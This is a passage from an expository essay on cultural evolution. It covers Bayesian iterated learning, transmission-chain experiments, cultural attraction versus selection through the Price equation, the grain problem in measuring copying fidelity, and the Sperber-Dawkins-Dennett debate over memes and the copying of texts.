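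Before hearing anything, a learner gives each possible language h a probability P(h), the *prior*. After hearing data d, the learner gives it the probability

P(h|d) = P(d|h) · P(h) / P(d)

which is the *posterior*. Here P(d|h) is the probability that a speaker of h would produce those sentences, and P(d) is their average probability over all languages, weighted by the prior. A language with a low prior isn't impossible to learn, but a learner needs more evidence to adopt it.

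The learner must then choose one language. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners choose at random according to the posterior probabilities, so a learner who thinks that language A is 70 per cent likely adopts it 70 per cent of the time. People often do something like this in experiments. Griffiths and Kalish prove that when such learners teach one another, the probability that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language converges on its prior probability, whatever language the first person spoke.

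The proof has two parts. The first shows that if the languages are already distributed according to the prior, learning leaves them that way.

1. Suppose the probability that the teacher speaks language h is P(h).
2. The probability that the learner hears data d is then exactly P(d).
3. The learner adopts h after hearing d with probability P(d|h) · P(h) / P(d).
4. To find the overall probability that the learner adopts h, multiply this by P(d) and add up over all possible data. P(d) cancels, which leaves P(h) times the sum of P(d|h).
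5. That sum is one, because a speaker of h must produce some data. The learner therefore adopts h with probability P(h), the same as the teacher.

The second part is a standard result about chains in which each step depends only on the one before. If the chain can eventually get from any language to any other and doesn't alternate in a fixed cycle, it approaches a single long-run distribution from every starting point. Since the prior is a distribution that learning leaves unchanged, it must be the one the chain approaches. Griffiths and Kalish also explain informally that the first person's language is a single piece of information, which influences the next few learners and then fades, while every new learner applies the prior again.

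For example, suppose a tale has two versions, A and B, and learners have a prior of 80 per cent for A. Each hears one telling, and one telling in ten is misleading, so that a teller of A seems to be telling B or the reverse. Learners then think A is 97 per cent likely if the telling sounded like A, and 31 per cent likely if it sounded like B. If they adopt each version with the probability they assign it, then, allowing for misleading tellings, 91 per cent of those who learn from a teller of A end up with A, as do 37 per cent of those who learn from a teller of B. Whatever mix of versions the population starts with, it settles at 80 per cent holding A, the same as the prior.

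More evidence slows this down but doesn't change the result. If each learner hears five tellings, 99 per cent of those who learn from a teller of A acquire A, and 97 per cent of those who learn from a teller of B acquire B. The gap between A's share and 80 per cent then takes about 17 generations to halve, compared with about one generation with a single telling. In this model, only perfect learning would preserve the original mixture for good.

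### Learners who choose the likeliest version

Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. The outcome then depends on both the learners' prior and how much information they get, and it no longer has to match the prior.

With the same two versions, prior and rate of misleading tellings, a learner who hears one telling now adopts whichever version it sounds like, because one telling is enough to outweigh the prior. Errors are then equally common in both directions, and the population settles at 50 per cent A, as if learners had no preference for A. A learner who hears two tellings adopts B only if both sound like B, because the prior tips the choice to A when the tellings conflict. The population then settles at 95 per cent A. If learners hear only one telling but have a prior of 95 per cent for A, that telling cannot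 persuade them of B, and everyone holds A after one generation.

How common a tradition is can show that people are biased towards it, but not how strong the bias is, unless researchers know how people learn. If learners sample from their posterior, a custom that 80 per cent of societies share reflects an 80 per cent prior. If they choose the most likely version instead, a weak preference can make a custom nearly universal, and a fairly strong one can have no effect on how common it is.

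The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same prior and learns from a single person. In later models where each learner hears several people, the outcome depends on the population's starting mixture as well as on the prior, so more of the past survives. Other models drop the assumption that the world has no effect on which languages people learn, and in these the structure of the world shapes the result alongside the prior. This fits the role attraction theorists give the environment.

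Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior as innate, because it covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and what people have learned elsewhere. A community's prior can therefore be partly cultural, and it may change. The theorem describes what happens while the prior stays the same.

### Chains of people in the laboratory

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied reconstruction long before anyone had a theorem about it. In the *serial reproduction* experiments described in *Remembering* (1932), one person studied a story or picture and reproduced it from memory, the next person studied that reproduction, and so on. In one chain, a Native American tale about ghosts became a short account of a fight and a death, with nothing supernatural left in it. Bartlett concluded that reproductions come to fit the expectations of the people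 who make them. But it is hard to measure how much a story has changed, and he had no independent measure of what his participants expected, so almost any change could have seemed to support him.

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky avoided both problems by using simple numerical relationships. Earlier experiments had shown that people most easily learn relationships in which one quantity rises in a straight line with another. The researchers put 288 undergraduates in 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted a vertical bar to the height they thought went with it. The computer gave the right answer on 50 training trials and then tested the student on 50 more without feedback. The student's test answers became the next student's training material, though no student knew this.

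The first student in each of 32 chains learned a straight rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random set of pairs, with eight chains starting from each. By the end, 28 chains had converged on the rising line, often after only a few generations. Three ended on the falling line, and one had not settled.

Two of the three chains that ended on the falling line had started with it. Most chains that started with the falling line left it, but students who learned it sometimes passed it on for several generations. Kalish and colleagues suggest that people's prior puts most weight on the rising line and some on the falling one. They also say that they would need much more data to be sure that the chains had reached their long-run distribution. The experiment is good evidence that people's biases determine the general direction of change, but it doesn't establish that people sample from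 their posterior as the theorem requires.

Rhythm is closer to real culture. *Music Evolution in the Laboratory*, a review, describes an experiment by Andrea Ravignani and colleagues in which people heard 32 random drum patterns and tried to repeat them on an electronic drum pad. The next person then tried to repeat what the last one had played. After eight generations, the patterns were more regular, easier to learn, and had features common in music around the world. For example, the times between beats tended to form simple ratios such as 1:1 or 2:1.

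A much wider study, *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, covered 39 groups in 15 countries, from city dwellers to Indigenous communities. Researchers played random rhythms, asked listeners to reproduce them, and used each reproduction as the next rhythm to copy. In every group, the reproductions moved towards rhythms with simple ratios, but groups differed in which ratios they favoured, often in line with local music. This suggests that both a general psychological factor and local ones are at work, although music and listeners presumably shape each other, since people grow up hearing the rhythms that earlier listeners preferred.

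Helena Miton and colleagues, including Sperber, tested a factor outside the mind. They predicted that chains of drummers would develop different rhythms depending on the distance between the drums and the order in which they had to strike them, because the hand takes longer to travel further. The rhythms diverged as predicted. Because the experimenters changed these conditions themselves, this is useful evidence that a physical layout can push a tradition in a particular direction without anyone preferring the result.

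People coordinate two movements most easily when they make them at the same time. *Adaptation to unstable coordination patterns in individual and joint actions* points out that copying errors should therefore move music towards patterns in which hands or players strike together. Yet many musical traditions keep patterns that are harder to coordinate, so other influences must outweigh that tendency. An experiment that tests only one factor can't measure how strong those influences are.

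Miton also studied bloodletting, or drawing blood as a treatment, with Claidière and Hugo Mercier. They considered three reasons why it might have spread: it worked, prestigious ancient doctors recommended it, or people find the idea naturally appealing. In anthropological records they found the practice in many unrelated cultures, which used it for different illnesses and in different ways. Its success is therefore unlikely to have come only from medical results or from the prestige of Western doctors.

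They then ran three experiments with chains of people in the United States, where bloodletting is not a customary treatment. Stories about it survived retelling better than stories about some other common treatments, and the versions that lasted best were also the most common around the world. In the last experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. This is the study's most direct evidence of reconstruction, because participants produced a practice that was not in the original story. It is weaker evidence for a universal tendency, since Americans may know about bloodletting from history lessons and films. The same experiments in a community that had never heard of bloodletting would be a better test.

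### Do attractors explain anything?

Critics have objected that the theory is circular. If an attractor is just a version that many people converge on, then calling a tradition an attractor only restates that it is common and stable, without explaining why.

Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, agree with Sperber that attractors explain nothing. They compare an attractor to a population's life expectancy, a useful statistical summary that doesn't cause anyone's death. They point out that people have made the same complaint about natural selection, arguing that "the fittest" are simply those who survive. Biologists avoid this circularity by making a claim about what advantage a trait gives in a particular environment, and that claim can turn out to be false. Attraction theorists likewise have to name a cause that would push learners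 in a certain direction and check whether it does.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues' best example is Morin's study of portraits. Psychologists already knew that people, including babies, pay more attention to faces that look straight at them. Morin predicted that where painters were free to choose, portraits would gradually shift towards a direct gaze. He found that shift in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty, after norms about where sitters should look had relaxed. The prediction could have failed, and the evidence about babies is independent of the history of art. The other example is opposition to genetically modified food, which some researchers explain by an intuition that living things have fixed essences. Scott-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the opposition, so on its own it is much weaker support.

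The reply works, but only if theorists keep the cause separate from the outcome, and the word "attractor" makes that harder. In *What are cultural attractors?*, Buskell (2017) finds four meanings in the literature: a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point where versions cluster, a variant that is becoming more common, and an equilibrium. Even in the three-version example, these meanings can apply to different versions. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as a type whose relative frequency tends to increase. If everyone starts with C, version A is the attractor, because it rises from nothing to 85 per cent. If everyone starts with A, it falls from 100 to 85 per cent and B rises, so B would be the attractor, although learners are changing the tale in the same way. The first meaning avoids this problem. It also helps answer the charge of circularity, because an experimenter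 can measure how individuals change a tale in a single retelling and then predict where a population should end up.

A claim about causes can also be wrong or incomplete, as one case from prehistoric art suggests. Some attraction theorists would expect composite creatures, which combine parts of different animals, to be memorable to people everywhere and so to become common wherever people make images. Cognition and Culture's *'The Origins of Monsters' Book Club* discusses the archaeologist David Wengrow's argument that these creatures were rare in Palaeolithic and Neolithic art and became stable and widespread only about 6,000 years ago. Wengrow suggests that new ways of reproducing images mechanically, along with the institutions of the first states, may have made the difference. If he is right, the creatures' appeal to all human minds was not enough to make them a lasting tradition until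 people's surroundings changed.

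## What happens when copying, attraction and selection act together

Most traditions, like images of composite creatures, probably depend on several causes. To work out their combined effect, members of both schools have used an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970.

### Two ways for an average to change

Suppose four potters make bowls that are 10, 12, 14 and 16 centimetres wide, an average of 13. The potter with the smallest bowls has no pupils, the next two have one each, and the potter with the largest has two. Every pupil makes bowls one centimetre narrower than their teacher's. The pupils' bowls are then 11, 13, 15 and 15 centimetres wide, so the average has risen to 13.5 even though each pupil's bowls are narrower than their teacher's.

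The average rose because the potters with larger bowls had more pupils. If the pupils had copied perfectly, it would have risen by 1.5 centimetres, to 14.5. Their errors took off one centimetre. The Price equation separates these two effects for any population:

w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)

Here x is a person's version of the trait, w is the number of people who learn from that person, and Δx is a learner's version minus the teacher's. A bar means an average, so Δx̄ is the change in the population's average. The covariance, Cov(w, x), is positive when people with higher values of x tend to have more learners. E(wΔx) is the average change during transmission, counting each teacher once for every learner. For the potters, w̄ is 1, the covariance is 1.5 and E(wΔx) is −1.

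Henrich and Boyd point out that the equation assumes nothing about how accurately people copy or whether ideas come in discrete units. It only divides the total change into two parts, so it can't show which school is right, but it does show what they need to measure. If the pupils' bowls had been 1.5 centimetres narrower than their teachers', the average would have stayed at 13, and an archaeologist who saw only the averages might think every potter had copied well.

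### Attraction sorts people, then selection chooses

Henrich and Boyd used the equation to analyse a population in which attraction is strong and selection is weak. Their example is beliefs about the Moon, each represented by a number x between 0 and 1. A person at 0 thinks the Moon is a conscious being whose moods and intentions explain its behaviour, and a person at 1 thinks it is a big rock that obeys physical laws. Values in between represent mixtures, such as the belief that the Moon's path follows physical laws but its colour shows its mood. Henrich and Boyd assume that mixtures are harder to think about, so 0 and 1 are both attractors.

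At each time step, everyone learns from someone in the previous step.

1. Learners choose whom to learn from. The chance that they choose a person with belief x is proportional to 1 + sx, where s is small. People who lean towards the rock therefore have slightly more learners, perhaps because they are more successful or more prominent.
2. Learners infer that person's belief and shift it towards an attractor. If x is below a boundary, m, they move it a fraction β₀ of the way to 0. If x is above m, they move it a fraction β₁ of the way to 1.

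In the simulation, 200 people start with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both fractions are 0.5, s is 0.05 and m is 0.6, so about 120 people start on the side of the conscious Moon and 80 on the side of the rock. Each step moves a person's belief halfway to the end point of the attractor on that person's side. After five steps, everyone's belief is within about 0.02 of either 0 or 1.

Henrich and Boyd apply the Price equation twice, once to the difference between the two groups and once to the changes inside each. Inside the groups, attraction is so much stronger than selection that selection hardly matters. Once everyone has settled at 0 or 1, the average belief is simply p, the share of people who believe in the rock. The share then changes at each step by

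Δp = p(w̄₁ − w̄)/w̄ = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp)

where w̄₁ is the average number of learners for people who believe in the rock and w̄ is the average for everyone. This is the standard equation for discrete variants that people copy perfectly. It no longer contains β₀ or β₁. From a start of 40 per cent, the rock gains a little over one percentage point in the next step, passes half the population after about eight steps, and reaches 99 per cent after about 103.

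Henrich and Boyd concluded that selection alone determines where the population ends up, even though attraction is ten times stronger in each act of learning. They also used the result to argue against Sperber and other critics, who believed in strong attractors but rejected models with discrete variants. If a subject has more than one attractor, strong attraction makes the discrete model accurate.

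Some real customs fall into a few discrete types. Henrich and Boyd cite a study of sharecropping in Illinois, where nearly all contracts split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. The contracts varied little within each community, even though the land varied a good deal. Henrich and Boyd suggest that simple ratios are easier to understand and remember, and that people who see an unusual contract tend to mistake it for one of the two usual ones.

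In small populations, chance can override weak selection. A standard approximation from population genetics implies that, from a start of 40 per cent, belief in the rock would almost always win in a population of 200 but would lose more than a third of the time in a population of 20. Henrich and Boyd's simulations show that drift matters more when the population is smaller or s is lower.

### When learners cross the boundary

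Claidière and Sperber objected to two of the model's assumptions. One is that selection favours a belief that is also an attractor. According to Acerbi and Mesoudi, Claidière and Sperber's counterexample is smoking. People who take up smoking copy a light smoker, but then move towards either giving up or smoking 25 cigarettes a day, so selection favours a rate at which nobody settles. Acerbi and Mesoudi say that the population ends up at whichever attractor draws in people who smoke at the favoured rate. This seems right if people strongly prefer to copy the light smoker. If the preference is as weak as in the Moon model, attraction will already have sorted everyone into the two groups, and the group that others copy more will win, which may not be the group at the attractor Acerbi and Mesoudi predict.

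The more important objection is that attraction in the model is deterministic. A learner who observes a belief just above the boundary always moves towards the rock, and no learner crosses the boundary. Weakening an attractor only makes people take longer to reach it. Claidière and Sperber argue that attraction is probabilistic, so a learner sometimes ends up near the other attractor.

A small change to the model shows why crossing matters. Suppose everyone already believes in either the conscious Moon or the rock. Let a be the probability that a learner who observes a believer in the rock ends up believing in the conscious Moon, and b the probability of the reverse. The share who believe in the rock at the next step is then

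p′ = [(1 − a)(1 + s)p + b(1 − p)] / (1 + sp)

In this example, s is still 0.05, and learners switch to believing the Moon is conscious four times as readily as they switch to believing it is a rock. Attraction alone would leave 20 per cent of people believing it is a rock, while selection alone would eventually convince everyone that it is. The table shows what happens when both act.

| Learners who cross to the conscious Moon (a) | Learners who cross to the rock (b) | Long-run share who believe in the rock |
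|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 80% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 64% |
| 4% | 1% | 43% |
| 8% | 2% | 29% |
| 20% | 5% | 23% |

The result is close to Henrich and Boyd's when crossing is rare compared with the advantage from selection, and close to what attraction alone would produce when crossing is common. If nobody crossed to the rock, belief in it would disappear once more than about 4.8 per cent of learners crossed the other way. The strength of selection matters just as much. If people copied believers in the rock twice as often as others, belief in it would settle at 84 per cent instead of 29 per cent in the row with 8 and 2 per cent.

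Henrich and Boyd's mathematics is therefore correct, but their conclusion depends on nobody crossing from one attractor to another. People do cross in experiments, as Kalish and colleagues' students did when they turned a falling line into a rising one. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's conclusion more convincing, but they think models can't settle the disagreement because modellers on either side can choose assumptions that suit them. We still lack measurements, taken in the same tradition, of both how often people cross and how strongly they prefer to copy some people over others.

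Attraction can also overcome conformist transmission, which protects a tradition from errors that have no particular direction. Morgan and Thompson report this result in their 2020 paper, *Biased transformation erases traditions sustained by conformist transmission*.

### One theory or two

In the following years, both sides tried to work out how much they really disagreed. In *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), a comment on a book by Richerson and Boyd, Sperber and Claidière wrote that much of the disagreement was only apparent. They thought that Richerson and Boyd had misread Sperber, and that Sperber was partly to blame because he had earlier misread them. But they thought the two sides really did disagree about the role of attraction.

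Henrich, Boyd and Richerson answered their critics in *Five Misunderstandings About Cultural Evolution* (2008). They rejected the views, both raised in their earlier exchange with Sperber, that models with gene-like units are useless because ideas are rarely discrete and that culture can't accumulate adaptations without such units. They also denied that the appeal of an idea's content is the only important influence on how it spreads. Sperber would presumably agree with this, since he never claimed that all factors of attraction lie in the mind.

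Claidière and colleagues sort models of culture into three nested classes. All the models are evolutionary, some evolutionary models are selectional, and some selectional models are replicative. They class cultural attraction as evolutionary, and as selectional only in certain circumstances. The relationship is easier to see in their matrix, which lists how many items of each type one item of another type will produce. Here is the matrix for the Moon example, with 4 and 1 per cent of learners crossing.

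| Belief that the learner observes | Learners who end up with the conscious Moon | Learners who end up with the rock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Moon | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Rock | 0.042 | 1.008 | 1.05 |

The difference between the totals represents selection, and the numbers of learners who end up with a different belief from the one they observed represent attraction. If those numbers are zero, everyone copies faithfully and only selection can change the population, whereas if the totals are equal, only attraction can change it. In this sense, faithful copying is a limiting case of a more general process.

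Acerbi and Mesoudi accept that the concept of attraction is general but doubt that this generality is useful. They distinguish a narrow sense of attraction, in which learners change what they receive in a particular direction, from an extended sense that covers every directional change in culture. In the extended sense, even conformity and copying successful people count as attraction, although researchers had already modelled both under other names. They add that population geneticists benefit from using less general models, because they can safely assume accurate inheritance. The narrow sense is more useful for measuring what each process contributes, since the extended sense leaves nothing to compare attraction with.

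As part of this reconciliation, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) wrote that attraction in the narrow sense seemed identical to Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, but Acerbi later distinguished the two in *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021). In guided variation, individuals arrive at more beneficial behaviour through learning, while the changes that cause attraction need not improve anything. For instance, English words that enter Hawaiian change to fit its smaller set of sounds, so eleven English consonants all become "k".

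Medieval scribes illustrate Morin's objection to separating copying from change. Many of their mistakes were attempts to restore the original where they thought the text was wrong. Other corrections did repair earlier errors, so the same skill both preserved texts and changed them. The Price equation still applies in such cases, but it measures only the net effect of the scribes' corrections.

None of this shows how often people copy faithfully. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), argues that people learn how to imitate from those around them, much as they learn to read. If she is right, fidelity could vary with upbringing, and there may be no fixed human level of it. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), the biologist and psychologist Daniel Nettle suggests another reason not to expect one theory to cover everything. He separates the study of cultural evolution,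 meaning the study of what individual learning does to a society over time, from the narrower claim that cultural change is a process of Darwinian selection, so people can accept the first without the second.

### Telling the processes apart

Acerbi and Mesoudi found only one experiment that had directly compared attraction and selection. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas passed urban legends that varied in how disgusting they were along chains of people. When participants had to retell the legends, the disgusting parts survived better. When participants could only choose which legends to read and pass on, without altering them, the less disgusting material vanished completely. Selection seems to have had the larger effect. But the two tasks were different, and both processes favored disgusting material, so the experiment doesn't show which would be stronger if they conflicted. Acerbi and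 Mesoudi suggest testing that case.

Archaeological evidence is harder to interpret. Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens compared prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada, which came in a few uniform types, with widely varied ones from California. They inferred that hunters in Nevada had copied successful people's designs, while those in California had modified theirs by trial and error. Mesoudi and Michael O'Brien later showed in an experiment that these two ways of learning can produce such patterns. In this case, individual changes made the arrowheads more varied, because trial and error can lead different people to different good designs.

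Even detailed historical data may not be enough to distinguish attraction from selection. In Morin's study of portraits, individual painters did not change much during their lives. The shift towards a direct gaze came from younger painters replacing older ones. The younger painters may have altered their teachers' style, which would be attraction, or copied paintings that already showed a direct gaze, which would be selection. Morin concedes that he can't tell which from his study, and that the answer may depend on whether researchers count painters or portraits.

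Acerbi and colleagues used simulations to look for clearer signs. They placed 100 items at random points in a square, which could represent the lengths and widths of 100 arrowheads. At each step, 100 new items replaced the old ones, each with one old item as its source. The table shows the three most important conditions.

| Condition | How each new item gets its source | How it differs from the source | Result |
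|---|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | At random | A random error | The population drifts |
| Copying with selection | The closer to the centre of two random items | A random error | The population stays near the centre |
| Attraction alone | At random | A shift, usually towards the centre | The population stays at the centre |

Attraction therefore kept the population stable without accurate copying or selection. Copying alone did not keep it stable, because even very small errors added up over thousands of steps. With perfect copying, though, chance would eventually leave every item descended from a single original, after about 200 steps on average for 100 items, and the population would then stop changing.

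Acerbi and colleagues also combined unselective copying with attraction, and found that more accurate copying made attraction stronger. Items close to the centre were more likely to undergo attraction, and accurate copying kept them there. This result partly reflects how the researchers set up the model. With the setting they report, an item halfway from the centre to the edge of the range underwent attraction about 7 per cent of the time, and one a hundredth of the way to the edge about 37 per cent. If learners most often corrected versions far from the attractor, accurate copying might not strengthen attraction as much.

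Acerbi and colleagues then started the whole population in one corner of the square, to look for differences that researchers could find in real data. When selection moved the population to the centre, new items differed from their sources about as much at the end as at the beginning. When attraction moved it there, new items differed greatly from their sources at first and then less and less. Experiments with artificial languages show the second pattern. Learners change the languages a lot in early generations and much less once the languages have become more structured.

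Selection also worked faster in larger populations, because a larger population is more likely to contain an item close to the centre, whereas attraction took about as long whatever the population size. Mesoudi found a similar pattern in a model he published the same year. Acerbi adds in *A continuum of fidelity and selection* that some empirical results seem to show a weaker effect of population size in areas of culture where attraction may matter more.

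Both tests have limits. Comparing items with their sources only helps while a tradition is still changing, and many old traditions settled before anyone recorded them. If attraction moves items only a short way at each step, the population approaches the centre gradually, much as it does under selection. Researchers who find an effect of population size can't assume that selection caused it, since larger populations differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as how much they trade with their neighbours.

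The balance probably depends on what people are learning. Acerbi and Mesoudi give the example of a Windsor knot. Someone who gets nine of its ten steps right ends up with a tangle, and it is hard to tell from the tangle what went wrong, so learners have little choice but to copy. In an experiment by Emma Flynn and Kenny Smith, how faithfully adults copied depended on both what they understood and whom they were watching. The adults watched someone retrieve a reward from a box using some steps that did nothing. When the experimenter demonstrated, they copied the useless steps even if the box was transparent and they could see that these had no effect. When another participant demonstrated, they copied the useless steps only if the box was opaque.

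Attraction and selection can also shape a single tradition at different levels. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that attraction explains why stories about the undead in general are so successful, since the undead break a few ordinary expectations and are easy to remember. They would also look to selection to explain why Dracula is more famous than other vampires.

### What counts as a faithful copy

In the Moon example, whether copying looks faithful depends on how precisely we record beliefs. To two decimal places, hardly any learner at the start had the same belief as the person they learned from, but every learner was on the same side of the boundary as that person.

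How faithful copying appears to be depends on how finely the copies are classified, which philosophers of science call the *grain problem*. *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution* (Charbonneau and Bourrat, 2021) illustrates it with learners whose versions scatter around the teacher's in a bell curve. The share of learners who fall into the same class as the teacher is 33 per cent with narrow classes, 68 per cent with wider ones and 95 per cent with the widest. If bowls scattered around the teacher's with a standard deviation of one centimetre, these classes would correspond to counting a bowl as a copy when it is within about four millimetres, one centimetre or two centimetres of the original.

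A copy that is faithful in fine detail is also faithful in broad outline, but the reverse need not be true. A potter who faithfully copies a shade called carnelian also copies the colour red, but one who copies red may use scarlet. Charbonneau and Bourrat illustrate this with the fresco of Christ in a Spanish church that Cecilia Giménez tried to restore. Reduced to a few large blocks of colour, the original and her version look much the same, but they look less alike as more detail is included.

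Charbonneau and Bourrat argue that some writers have exploited the freedom to choose how coarsely they describe a tradition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended the idea of memes, treated pasta as one, so someone who learns to make ravioli from a cook who makes lasagne has still learned to make pasta. But if researchers can always choose a coarser description when copying turns out to be inaccurate, no evidence could count against the claim that culture replicates. They could also make any copying look inaccurate by choosing a finer description, since every performance of a song is unique if described in enough detail.

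The kind of learning researchers observe can depend on how finely they describe the behavior. In one experiment, infants saw an adult switch on a light box with her forehead, although she could have used her hands. Many infants then used their heads too, which looks like imitation. In an unpublished study that Charbonneau and Bourrat describe, György Gergely and Ildikó Király recorded which part of the head the infants used, and found that it was mostly the mouth or nose and rarely the forehead. At this level of detail, the infants had adopted the goal of touching the box with the head and worked out their own way of doing it.

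This does not make measurements of fidelity arbitrary. Once researchers have chosen a level of detail, whether a pot is carnelian is a matter of fact. Charbonneau and Bourrat criticize the general claim that human culture lasts because people copy faithfully. Charbonneau had already questioned whether a single notion of fidelity could explain why culture lasts. One reply is that people may copy more accurately than chimpanzees at every level of detail, which would avoid the problem. Charbonneau and Bourrat answer that this would only describe a difference between the species, and that to explain it, researchers would still have to find out what people's minds do differently.

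Their argument also affects how the Price equation divides change between selection and transmission, because the division depends on how researchers define x. If they record exact beliefs about the Moon, attraction dominates the early steps. If they record only which side people are on and nobody crosses, the whole change comes from selection. The crossing rates in the table still have to be discovered, because a different description cannot stop learners from crossing between the two beliefs unless it is so coarse that it merges them.

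Charbonneau and Bourrat suggest that researchers could agree on a standard level of detail for each kind of tradition, which would at least keep them from misunderstanding one another, or measure the same tradition at many levels and look for where fidelity changes sharply. The second option seems more promising because the result would depend less on convention. In the sharecropping example, such a study would presumably find that people preserve the choice between the two main contracts much better than the details of each.

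Bourrat, in *Grains of description in biological and cultural transmission*, argues that genetics has a privileged level of detail for describing what is transmitted, because organisms pass on genotypes, which can be distinguished from the bodies and behaviour they help to produce. Most culture has no such level, because learners usually have to work from the finished bowl, song or story.

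## Fixed wording and changing meaning in written and memorised texts

Texts come closer to exact copying than any other human tradition. Two manuscripts of the same poem may differ in ink, page size and handwriting, but anyone who knows the script can check whether they contain the same letters in the same order. People can preserve that order far better than the size of a bowl or the details of a story. Texts are therefore useful for studying what exact copying preserves and what it doesn't.

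### Why letters are easy to copy

Scribes recognise each mark on a page as one of a small set of letters and write that letter in their own hand, rather than reproducing the mark's exact shape. If a letter is badly formed but still recognisable, the next scribe writes it properly, and the fault disappears.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much this helps. In many styles of handwriting, h and n differ mainly in the height of the left-hand stroke. Suppose that scribes aim for 10 millimetres in an h and 5 in an n, that their strokes vary around the target with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, and that readers take anything above 7.5 for an h. Readers will then misread an h only if its stroke is at least five standard deviations too short, which happens about once in 3.5 million letters.

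Suppose people who have never seen the alphabet copy the same marks as drawings, with equally steady hands. They reproduce each stroke at the height they see, so their errors add up, much as the potters' errors did in Eerkens and Lipo's simulation. The table shows how many of the original h's look like n's after successive copies.

| Successive copies | Copied as drawings | Copied as letters |
|---|---|---|
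| 1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 25 | 16 per cent | 1 in 140,000 |
| 100 | 31 per cent | 1 in 35,000 |

The advantage depends on the letters differing enough in shape compared with how much the scribes' strokes vary. If the strokes vary twice as much, a scribe misreads about one h in 160, and after 100 successive copies more than a third of the h's have become n's, which is hardly better than copying the letters as drawings.

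In Sperber's terms, each letter is an attractor, and literacy is a local, cultural factor of attraction. Copies rarely cross from one letter to another, so the original text has a lasting effect on later copies. At the crossing rate in the first example, it would take about 1.2 million successive copies for half the difference between a page of h's and a page of n's to fade. Attraction and faithful copying are therefore compatible at the level of letters, because scribes preserve the text by converging on the same few shapes.

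### Folding a boat and drawing one

Dawkins thought that much of culture has this property. In Time's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), he recalls that when he was about nine, his father taught him to fold a square of paper into a Chinese junk. The paper passes through several recognisable stages on the way, including a catamaran and a cupboard with doors. Dawkins taught his school friends, and the skill spread through the school like measles. His father had learned it at the same school 25 years earlier, during a similar craze that the matron had started.

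Dawkins adapted that essay from his foreword to the psychologist Susan Blackmore's book *The Meme Machine*, where he describes a thought experiment. A child sees a picture of a junk and draws it, the next child copies the drawing, and so on down a line of twenty. The last drawing will probably look little like a junk. In a second line, each child learns to fold a paper junk by watching the child before. Some lines will fail because somebody forgets a step. But where nobody does, the last junk may be as good as the first, because the children are copying instructions, which lets them correct small errors. If a child folds a corner slightly short of the centre, the next child sees that it was meant to reach the centre and folds it there.

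Sperber replied in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of very similar items, each helping to cause the next, may still involve no inheritance of the kind Dawkins had in mind. He argued that for B to be a true copy of A, A must help to cause B, the two must be alike in the relevant respects, and the process that produces B must get from A the information that makes them alike.

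Sperber's argument depends mostly on the third condition. If people draw a meaningless scribble from memory, the results are poor, and copies of copies are worse. If they draw a five-pointed star, the results are good, and some may be more regular than the original. Sperber explains that people recognise a star and then draw the star they already know. The regularity comes from what they know, so the third condition fails. The same applies to the paper junk. A child watching another child fold one sees only hands moving paper. To know that the corner should reach the centre, she has to work out what the other child intended, and she can do that only because she already knows what a centre is and that people tend to fold to it.

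One of several replies from defenders of memes is a 2010 blog post, *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"*, which argues that everyone who draws a star must have seen one before and is therefore copying it. This is more convincing for letters than for stars. Someone who understands the idea of a regular star can draw one without remembering any particular example, but nobody could work out what an R looks like without having seen one. The alphabet is a tradition that each generation has to learn from the last. Learners have an unusually good chance of learning it accurately because they see every letter thousands of times in many people's writing, and following the majority works best under those conditions.

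The post also points out that a scribble is harder to remember because no rule summarises it. This is true but hardly counts against Sperber, since a rule helps only someone who already knows it.

*More Memetic Misunderstandings*, an essay by another defender of memes, answers Sperber's demand for evidence by noting that people often copy passages of text exactly. It also discusses his example of a joke whose teller laughs to mark the punchline. A listener who retells the joke laughs in the same place, but with their own laugh. The essay argues that the first teller passes on the idea of a laugh. That seems right about the laugh's placement, but it concedes that the sound comes from the second teller.

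Dennett gives the strongest reply in his essay *From Typo to Thinko* (2006), which the blog post *The Memetic Mind, Not* (2013) quotes at length. He accepts that people who copy a star or a word are producing something they already know how to make. But he argues that accurate copying is possible only because there is a small repertoire of such productions, which he calls an alphabet. The machinery that copies DNA works the same way. It responds to each of four chemical letters by adding a standard one, and ignores small irregularities. If supplying the standard form meant that a process wasn't copying, DNA would not be copied either.

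Sperber's third condition gives a clearer answer if we apply it separately to the letters and to their order. In Dennett's example, Tommy writes "SePERaTE" on the blackboard and Billy writes "seperate" in his notebook. Billy learned the shapes of his letters at school, but he got their order, including the mistake, from Tommy. He has therefore reconstructed the letters and copied the word.

The order of the letters carries nearly all the information in a text. With 26 possibilities for each letter, there are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings. A scribe who knows the alphabet can keep each letter well formed, but that knowledge would never lead him to the text of Isaiah. A drawing of a star passes on little more than the choice of one shape from a fairly short list of familiar ones. The paper junk falls somewhere in between, since the learner supplies the precision of the folds but gets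 their order from the person demonstrating. Sperber is right that instructions correct themselves only for learners who know what is intended, but learners can still copy something arbitrary that they could not have supplied themselves.

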